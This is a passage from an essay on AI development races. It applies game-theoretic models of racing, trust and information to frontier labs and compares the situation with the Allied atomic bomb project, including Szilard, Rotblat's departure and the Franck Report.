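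A well-meaning newcomer's effect on the race depends on its enmity, *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the same reasoning works if the teams differ. If the newcomer's *e* is 0.1, the leader can stay completely safe, because 0.1 divided by 0.1 is 1. But the leader has to know this, and if it mistakes the newcomer for an ordinary rival with an *e* of 0.5, it cuts its safety to 0.2. People who start a company because they can't bear the thought of the leader winning do have a high *e*, however good their reasons.

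If the newcomer instead enters in front, with a capability of 0.9, it leads by 0.1 and has to cut its own safety to 0.2 to keep the old leader from overtaking it. A careful company has then replaced a leader that was taking no risk, and now takes an 80% risk itself.

### More teams and more information

The model's other results depend on how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Each team draws its capability at random between zero and some maximum. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so risk-taking can easily outweigh capability when the maximum is 0.4 but usually can't when it is 6. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a few cases.

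| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams than when there are fewer.

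Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race. Knowing that a rival is just behind lets a team judge this. Armstrong and colleagues call such knowledge an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off without it. This would be awkward for people who want AI companies to be open about their progress.

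Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that the original model's result depends on the unrealistic assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Research also involves luck, so they added a number for "decisiveness". At zero the winner is random, and as the number grows, the better performer wins more reliably. At a decisiveness of 6, for example, a side whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time.

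Learning each other's capabilities can let rivals relax if they are far apart, but it tempts them to cut corners if they are close. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains them little, so the calming effect is larger. In the paper's illustration, full information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Knowing nobody's capability, including one's own, is at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but real companies can hardly choose that.

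In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggested that openness is probably helpful in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warned readers not to rely too much on any one model, including theirs. It is uncertain whether AI is still at such a stage. If recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of a few weeks into an unbeatable one, the race may have become much more decisive, and the original worry about information would return.

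### Three games that look like a race

People who say nobody can stop the AI race often call it a prisoner's dilemma, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon do in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. A philosophy teacher disputes this in the LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, using a model in which two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both build, each is equally likely to be first. If the first system is misaligned, both sides suffer the catastrophe.

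Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90, and both sides get 0 if neither builds. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a side that builds alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. In each cell below, your payoff comes first and your rival's second.

| Chance of catastrophe 5% | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| You build | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

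This is a prisoner's dilemma. You both build and get −4.5 each, although you would each get 0 if you both held back. A promise to hold back won't last unless something enforces it.

Now raise the chance of catastrophe to 20% and leave everything else the same.

| Chance of catastrophe 20% | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| You build | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

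A race is a stag hunt if each side wants to hold back when its rival holds back and to build when its rival builds. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable, but both sides prefer restraint, so an agreement needs only enough checking to convince each side that the other is keeping to it.

In the last game, the winner always dies along with everyone else.

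| Chance of catastrophe 100% | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −90, −90 |
| You build | −90, −90 | −90, −90 |

Here you can never gain by building, but you also can't lose by it if you are sure that your rival will build. Tan uses a similar point in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China speed up AI investment even though both acknowledge that it could be catastrophic. If your rival will build anyway, and its failure would ruin you as surely as your own, you face the same danger whether or not you build, so only the prize can influence your decision.

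The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe is high enough that building alone is worth only as much as mutual restraint. That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in these tables. It falls to 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if it is only equally bad. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That holds only for someone who thinks losing everything is no worse than winning is good.

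The post concludes that restraint should be possible by the companies' own estimates. This is too confident, because several of those estimates are close to 10%, where a small change in the values assigned to the outcomes changes which game the companies are playing. One reader also pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure aging may value winning almost as much as they fear a catastrophe. For such a leader, the race could still be a prisoner's dilemma at 30% or 40%.

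Even in a stag hunt, the right choice depends on how much you trust your rival, though you need less trust the more dangerous you think superintelligence is. With the payoffs above and a 12% chance of catastrophe, holding back is the better choice if you think there is at least an 81% chance that your rival will too. That threshold falls to 44% when the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and to 11% when it is 50%.

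Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Suppose you put it at 20% and your rival puts it at 5%, so your rival will build whatever you do. If you know this, your choice is between −26 for stopping and −18 for building, so you build too, although you would gladly have stopped if your rival had been as worried as you. Holden Karnofsky assumes roughly this situation in his defense of Anthropic, since he thinks most of its competitors don't want to slow down. You would also build if your rival were just as worried but you didn't know it. Public statements such as those Sam Altman and Musk made in September 2026 could therefore change what other developers ought to do, if those developers believe them.

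For countries, the choice may be less stark than building or giving up. In the model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first, and safely, but its chances are lower if its rival races. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas give the following results for two evenly matched states when luck plays a small part and the winner takes everything:

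- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

If one state is instead ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale, and a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the other races anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought of a large lead as a source of safety, but the state that is behind may be desperate enough to race even when the leader is cautious.

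Katzke and Futerman (2024) also think that the race is a problem of trust. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, as people who favor racing believe, then racing to build it would make both war between great powers and loss of control more likely. If they are right, the reasons for racing are also reasons to want an agreement.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side feel less safe. The other side then does the same, and both end up in more danger, although neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the classic article on it, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, in 1978. As Emery-Xu and colleagues note, he had already argued that states tend to be too pessimistic about why a rival is arming.

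The founding of OpenAI fits this pattern quite well. Its founders saw it as protection against Google and Demis Hassabis saw it as a well-funded competitor for the same researchers, and both were right.

AI makes the dilemma worse because a company that wants strong models for safety research and a company that wants to win need much the same things: computing power, talented researchers and the best model they can train. Outsiders can see these long before they can judge either company's motives. In the stag hunt with a 20% chance of catastrophe, if a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that you will hold back, and your defensive purchase of computer chips lowers that estimate to 40%, the purchase does harm because the rival should then build.

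Secrecy makes countries more likely to overestimate their rivals. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Allied physicists had also overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb during the Second World War.

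A safety-minded company can ease the problem by doing things that would hardly help a company bent on winning. It can publish its safety methods, let outsiders verify how much computing power it uses for training, or accept a limit that takes effect when its rivals accept the same one. Declaring good intentions helps much less, since a company bent on winning would do that too.

### Newcomers and restraint in recent models

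*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of doom rises.

They also found that above a certain number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate" and hope to win, as Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026). This result is probably the clearest formal answer to why a self-interested company would build what it fears. It also explains why the company might sincerely ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone would leave it better off.

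The same model gives some support to founding a safety-minded developer. If a firm credibly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down in response. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that cautious public entry can improve matters "in some environments", and the result depends on rivals believing the commitment. A private company that needs investors and wants the best model on the market will have more trouble convincing them than a public project would.

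Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between identical labs. Each lab gains from arriving early but counts only its own losses from a catastrophe. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three labs race at full speed, a figure taken from a published scenario, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts. With two labs the risk is 53%, and with four it is 81%. If a common rule held all three labs to the pace that is best for them jointly, the dangerous period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

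Gan also calculated that if only one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is a considerable gain, but only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. But the others speed up if one lab cuts its research slightly and the prize for leading is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

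In one version of the model, openness works nearly as OpenAI's founders first hoped. If every lab immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals and the kind of unscrupulous builder Ilya Sutskever worried about, and real labs publish late and keep some results private.

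Gan's model treats all labs as equally careful, so it can't show whether an unusually careful newcomer makes up for the extra competition. Going from two labs to three adds 22 percentage points of risk, which the newcomer's extra care would have to offset. That increase is larger than any in the example of A, B and C.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger begins when the stronger firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they hold back out of self-interest, without government intervention. In between, either behavior can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier.

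In this model, secrecy is harmful because a firm that can hide what it has built for some months before releasing it can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting. This is consistent with the information hazard, in which knowing that a rival is close can make a single sprint more dangerous. Rivals who want to slow down together still need to be able to see whether the other is slowing down.

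Experiments suggest that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were trailing chose unsafe development more often, and participants also took account of their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes such a game, in which a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. A company that chooses unsafe moves more often is more likely to lose everything at the end. Advanced language models that played the game tended toward extreme strategies, while people varied more.

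These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI companies, because an unlucky player lost their own winnings but harmed nobody else. The players' habit of copying an opponent's last move is somewhat encouraging, since it means caution can spread as well as recklessness.

### What the results assume

Most of these models have a single winner. There is less reason to hurry if coming second is nearly as good as winning. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states can agree to pause once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That threshold falls to about 0.8 times if the winner gets a 70% advantage instead of everything. Developers may also overestimate how long a lead will last. RAND warns that analysts can overreact to a temporary lead or fail to notice when one is becoming permanent.

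A race with several winners may also produce several dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions also matter, because each side then suffers less of the harm from its own carelessness. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a laggard that might use a risky technology before learning to make it safe. The laggard waits until it has caught up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, but it is more dangerous if it hates the leader.

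The models also assume that safety work slows development. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that companies which delay a release for more testing can lose customers to less careful competitors. The assumption is weaker for safety measures that barely reduce speed or capability. But safer technology can encourage developers to hurry. When Gan made all three labs use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs also raised the share they used for capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk fell only from 75% to 54%.

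Nearly all the models assume that a catastrophe would hit every competitor. This is reasonable for loss of control but less so for many kinds of misuse, where a careless company might mainly harm its own customers or country. The shared danger makes mutual restraint possible, as Root (2026) also suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. It helps only if competitors believe in it, and a developer who thinks the risk is close to zero still faces the prisoner's dilemma.

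The payoffs usually include only the competitors' own losses. In the models of firms, those losses are mostly future profit, and everyone else's deaths are left out. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also took society's losses into account.

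## The atomic bomb scientists and the German threat

Game theorists have to assume how much a competitor fears its rival and how much it knows about the rival's progress, but historians can largely check both for the atomic bomb. Many of the physicists who started the British and American projects did so because they thought Germany might build a bomb first. Historians now know what the Germans were doing, roughly when the Allies found out, and how the physicists responded.

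### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron split an atom and the atom released two more neutrons, these could split two more atoms, and so on. A large enough lump of the right element might then explode. Szilard didn't know which element would work. But he feared a war in which Germany had such a weapon, so he patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

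In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how quickly efforts to keep chain reactions secret then failed. Szilard meant to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to say nothing about them, but a bad cold delayed him. Within about a week, both men and Robert Oppenheimer had thought of chain reactions themselves. In March 1939 Szilard and Edward Teller argued with Fermi about whether to publish. Fermi wanted to, but gave way because he was outnumbered. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, in March and April. On 29 April, a week after its second paper, German officials held a secret meeting about fission, and a secret project in the war office followed.

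Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, which might come to nothing, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would work and take precautions.

Szilard had more success later. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite works well for slowing neutrons in a nuclear reactor. German physicists measured graphite badly, rejected it, and came to depend on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably contributed to this, but Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Szilard also got another physicist to hold back a letter explaining how to make plutonium. But when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals, Soviet scientists guessed that America was working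 on a bomb.

### The letter and the memorandum

Secrecy couldn't stop German physicists from having the same ideas, so Szilard also tried to get the American government to act. With help from Teller and Eugene Wigner, he prepared a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". His only evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments with uranium.

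The evidence was thin, but the suspicion was correct, since the German project had begun that spring. Many others had the same fear. According to The Spectator, the novelist C. P. Snow wrote in 1939 that if America didn't make a bomb that year, Germany might make one the next.

Einstein's letter had less effect than its fame suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, and the American project spent only about $15 million in its first three years. The United States committed to building a bomb largely because of British work, which began with a memorandum by two refugees.

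In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at the University of Birmingham, considered a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. An earlier published estimate had put the amount of uranium needed at 13 to 44 tons. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a pound or two of uranium-235 would be enough. Their estimate was much too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it showed that an aircraft might be able to carry such a weapon.

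Frisch and Peierls also considered whether Britain should use an atomic bomb. The wind would spread radioactive material, so the bomb would probably kill many civilians wherever it was dropped. Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that this might make it "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They still recommended starting production as soon as possible. They argued that no shelter could protect people on a large scale, so the best answer to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". This is deterrence, or preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation.

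According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls thought it quite possible that Germany was building a bomb, because so much of the research was public. They allowed that nobody in Germany might have had the idea, in which case it was vital to keep theirs secret. When people later asked Frisch why he hadn't dropped the subject, he said that the idea was reasonably obvious and that "very probably some German scientists had had the same idea".

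Frisch and Peierls's argument requires only a serious possibility that Germany would build a bomb, and that possibility existed in 1940. Its weakness is that it justifies owning a bomb only as a deterrent, and they had no way to hold a government to that purpose. In 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had none.

James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, led much of the British research that followed. In a 1969 interview with the historian Charles Weiner, published as *James Chadwick*, he recalled realizing in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible — it was inevitable". He believed that others would think of it before long and that some country would act on it. He had nobody to talk to, because his chief colleagues, Frisch and the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, were not British citizens. He began taking sleeping pills and thought he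 had taken them every night in the 28 years since.

Chadwick reasoned much like people who now say that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, but these were not independent attempts. British physicists had worked on the American project, Soviet spies had stolen its designs, and after Hiroshima every government knew that a bomb would work. Ord considers that last fact one of the most important secrets, because governments had hesitated to spend so much on something that might fail. The later bombs therefore don't prove that somebody would have built one in the 1940s if the Allies hadn't.

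### What the Allies feared and what Germany was doing

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans expected to have a bomb. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) reports that some scientists warned Roosevelt that Germany might be two years ahead.

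Compton had no intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as clever as his own and had started sooner. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine but also self-serving, because it supported his case for speeding up the American work.

Fear also led the Americans to consider radioactive poison as a weapon. In late 1942 they realized that an enemy with a working reactor could poison food supplies with radioactive material, and they worried that Germany might have had one for years. By mid-1943 some of the leading scientists were working out which radioactive substances would make the best poison for their own side to use. They dropped the idea after deciding that Germany was unlikely to attack this way.

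In 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the German authorities decided not to build a bomb on an industrial scale. They thought it would take an immense effort that they could not spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed during the war either. Werner Heisenberg and others went on with small reactor experiments. They came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction in early 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived, but never achieved one.

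Historians disagree about how dangerous the German project could have become. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, writes that the Germans came "nowhere close" for reasons including poor coordination, low priority and limited resources. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, conclude that nobody on the project worked on a bomb or on plutonium. Ord reports that the Germans had understood by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb, and that they later looked for some but lacked a strong enough neutron source. Ord's account conflicts with Popp and de Klerk's, unless a theoretical idea and a failed search don't count as work.

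Ord thinks that, even in hindsight, a German bomb was a serious threat. Germany made an early political commitment and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. I find the comparison with rockets only partly convincing, because Germany would also have had to build and run enormous uranium plants while the Allies were bombing its industry. Ord thinks Germany's main handicap was a shortage of exceptional physicists. About half of its frequently cited nuclear physicists emigrated after 1933, and several of them worked on the Allied bomb.

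Another dispute is whether Heisenberg held the project back on purpose. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) quotes the journalist Thomas Powers, who argued that Heisenberg "killed" it. The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where Walker's history *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* begins. The British held ten German scientists there from July 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations.

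When the captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that it was a uranium bomb. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that Germany had failed because its physicists hadn't wanted to succeed, on principle. Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, answered that he didn't believe that but was thankful they had failed. Heisenberg's disbelief is good evidence that the Germans hadn't known how far ahead the Americans were. Weizsäcker's explanation is much weaker evidence about their motives, because he offered it just after learning that the Americans had built the bomb first, when it was a very convenient explanation.

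It was still not foolish to start the Allied project, since nobody in Britain in 1940 could have known what Germany would decide in 1942. Ord concludes that racing was a reasonable way to make sure Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb, though it probably made a German bomb somewhat more likely, because signs of American work slightly sped up the German project. He thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their project if they had known in 1942 how much the Americans were about to do. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that much of the American secrecy was meant to prevent this.

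The German threat is a weaker justification for the large American effort than for the early research. The United States had spent $1.83 billion on the bomb by August 1945, more than 99% of it after the autumn of 1942, when Germany had already decided not to compete. The Americans didn't know this, and Ord is surprised at how little the Allies spied on a project they feared. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, set up a group to gather intelligence on the German one only in late 1943, more than a year after taking charge.

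### When the original reason lapsed

Wellerstein warns that there was no single moment when the Allies "knew" they were not in a race with Germany. They grew more confident of this over about eighteen months, starting with their leaders.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Germany decides against an industrial effort | German officials and physicists |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German project is going nowhere | British intelligence, then Groves's intelligence staff |
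| January 1944 | Groves agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but won't rule it out | Groves and senior British officials |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, speaks of the race in the past tense | A few members of Congress |
| November 1944 | The Alsos mission finds German papers in Strasbourg | Groves, Chadwick and Rotblat, among others |
| Spring 1945 | Alsos seizes the remaining laboratories and scientists | The project's leaders |
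| May 1945 | Germany surrenders | Everyone |

Alsos was a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies, and sometimes went ahead of them, to find out about German research. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time". Quinn quotes Goudsmit's later description of the Strasbourg papers as "irrefutable", but according to Wellerstein, Goudsmit wanted more evidence at the time, and Groves was not entirely convinced until the following spring.

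Groves could not easily rule out a German bomb, because British intelligence could report only that it saw no sign of a project, and a well-hidden one might have looked the same. But he demanded proof that almost nothing short of occupying Germany could provide. Wellerstein points out that this was convenient for Groves, because a German bomb was so unacceptable that even a slight chance of one could justify nearly anything.

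The project's leaders had also begun to consider other uses for the bomb. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the work would change if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Most of the scientists were not thinking of using the bomb on Japan. Rotblat told Arjun Makhijani that they never imagined doing so and never worried about a Japanese bomb. The project's workforce peaked at more than 125,000 people in June 1944, when Stimson was already describing the race as over.

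It is hard to say when the ordinary scientists learned that Germany was not a threat. Wellerstein thinks that those at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where they designed the bomb, had realized by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, that Groves tried to limit the news from Alsos to keep people working. But after May 1945, nobody could still have believed that Germany was a threat.

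### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat joined the British work in 1939 because he feared a German bomb and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. He arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes a dinner that March at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day in the war against Germany.

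Rotblat stayed for another eight months. The bomb took so much work even with American resources that he thought a German one unlikely, but he worried that the Germans might find a shortcut. In November, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave at once. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

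He had what critics of the AI companies call a stopping condition, a circumstance in which a builder says it would pause or quit. He worked on the atomic bomb because of the threat of a German one, so he stopped when he learned that Germany had none.

Rotblat's moral objection was probably not the only reason he left the project. Wellerstein reports the view of Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, that the project partly pushed him out. Groves worried that foreign scientists would take secrets home, and Chadwick had reasons to remove non-British members from his team. Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality, and his wife was trapped in Poland. He once admitted that he had left personal matters out of his account and that they were not unimportant. He also went on teaching nuclear physics to people who would work on the British bomb. None of this shows that his moral reason was false.

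His departure also had no influence on his colleagues. Security officers had a file accusing him of spying, which he says he easily disproved, but they still forbade him to explain why he was leaving. A writer in The New York Review of Books who had talked to him says the officers threatened him with arrest. He told people he was worried about his wife, and the public learned his real reason only in 1985. Jonathan Glover argues that a refusal can encourage others to refuse, but this can happen only if the others hear about it.

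### Why the others stayed

Rotblat wondered why so many scientists who had come because of Germany did not leave when that reason was gone. From conversations before and after he left, he gathered several answers:

- Most often they gave scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought they should discuss the bomb's use only after the first test.
- Some wanted to wait longer still, because a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. They would work against any further use of the bomb once there was peace.
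- Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they said so alone.

Rotblat thought even these people were a minority. He wrote that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it would be used.

Curiosity and the wish to save lives both led people to put off taking a stand, and the delay left them almost no chance to influence how the bomb was used. The first test took place near Alamogordo on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later, so anyone who waited for peace before acting was too late.

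The war with Japan still gave them a real reason. By 1945 the United States was preparing an invasion that might have killed more people than the bombs did. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat said that Japanese cruelty to prisoners had also changed many colleagues' minds. He thought that war makes people abandon their moral values, and in 1985 he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

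Some scientists never considered leaving. The physicist Robert Wilson, who led a division at Los Alamos, said in the 1981 film *The Day After Trinity* that he could no longer understand why Germany's surrender hadn't made him stop and think. The work had its own momentum by then, and the problems Oppenheimer later called "technically sweet" also attracted scientists. Politicians were under pressure too. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, Truman's adviser and soon his secretary of state, telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

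If many physicists had left with Rotblat, they might have delayed the plutonium bomb, which depended on a few experts who were solving the very difficult problem of compressing the plutonium evenly with explosives. The uranium bomb was much simpler, and by late 1944 it depended mainly on enormous plants that were already running. Even a mass resignation would therefore probably not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima, unless it had changed the politicians' minds.

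### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Some scientists who stayed tried to influence what the government did with the bomb, though they had little standing to do so. When Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a committee of senior officials in 1941, Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy or suggest ideas. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr appealed directly to Roosevelt, urging him to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but Churchill rejected the idea completely.

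The best-known attempt came from Chicago, where scientists had less work left by 1945 and had time to think. In June, James Franck, a German refugee who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard. The Franck Report argued that the United States couldn't keep its lead for more than a few years, because other countries could discover the same science. If the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would trust it less and an arms race would be harder to prevent. The report proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of many nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

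Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Stimson was away, so Franck left it at his office with a covering note by Compton, who complained that Franck's committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. It isn't clear that Stimson ever read the report. His advisory group, the Interim Committee, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. It did ask four leading scientists, Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, to look for a harmless demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender. On 16 June they answered that they could suggest none likely to end the war.

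Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version on 17 July, the day after the first test. They wrote that they had feared a German atomic attack, against which the only defense might be a counterattack, but that "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities and the danger of an arms race.

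Truman never saw Szilard's petition. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy. Groves held it until 1 August, a week after the army had received the order to drop the bomb, and then sent it to Stimson's office. Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, but he seems to confuse it with Szilard's earlier visit to Byrnes. According to Ord, the petition's main result was that Groves took action against Szilard and dismissed many of the signers.

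Not all the scientists agreed with the petition. That month, Compton had about 150 people polled at the Chicago laboratory. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively end the war. The largest group, 46%, chose a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender. That wording was so vague that Compton could read it as support for the government's plan. Teller thought that using the bomb in combat might help prevent later wars by showing people how terrible it was.

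People who stayed in the project thus had no more effect on the bombing than Rotblat did by leaving. Their influence came later, when veterans of the project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945 and campaigned, with some success, for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States.

The arms race the scientists had feared was already under way, and their work, which began as protection against Germany, had helped speed it up. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet project one to two years.

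### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to study bomb design. Teller pointed out that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than any earlier event on Earth, and suggested that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which would fuse more nitrogen, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in a similar way.

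Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell Compton in person. Compton had warned that same June that Germany might have atomic bombs in 1943, yet he later recalled being willing to lose the race, thinking it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found that Teller had made unrealistic assumptions. A fire in the air could keep spreading only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Further calculations convinced the group, Teller included, that a runaway fire was impossible.

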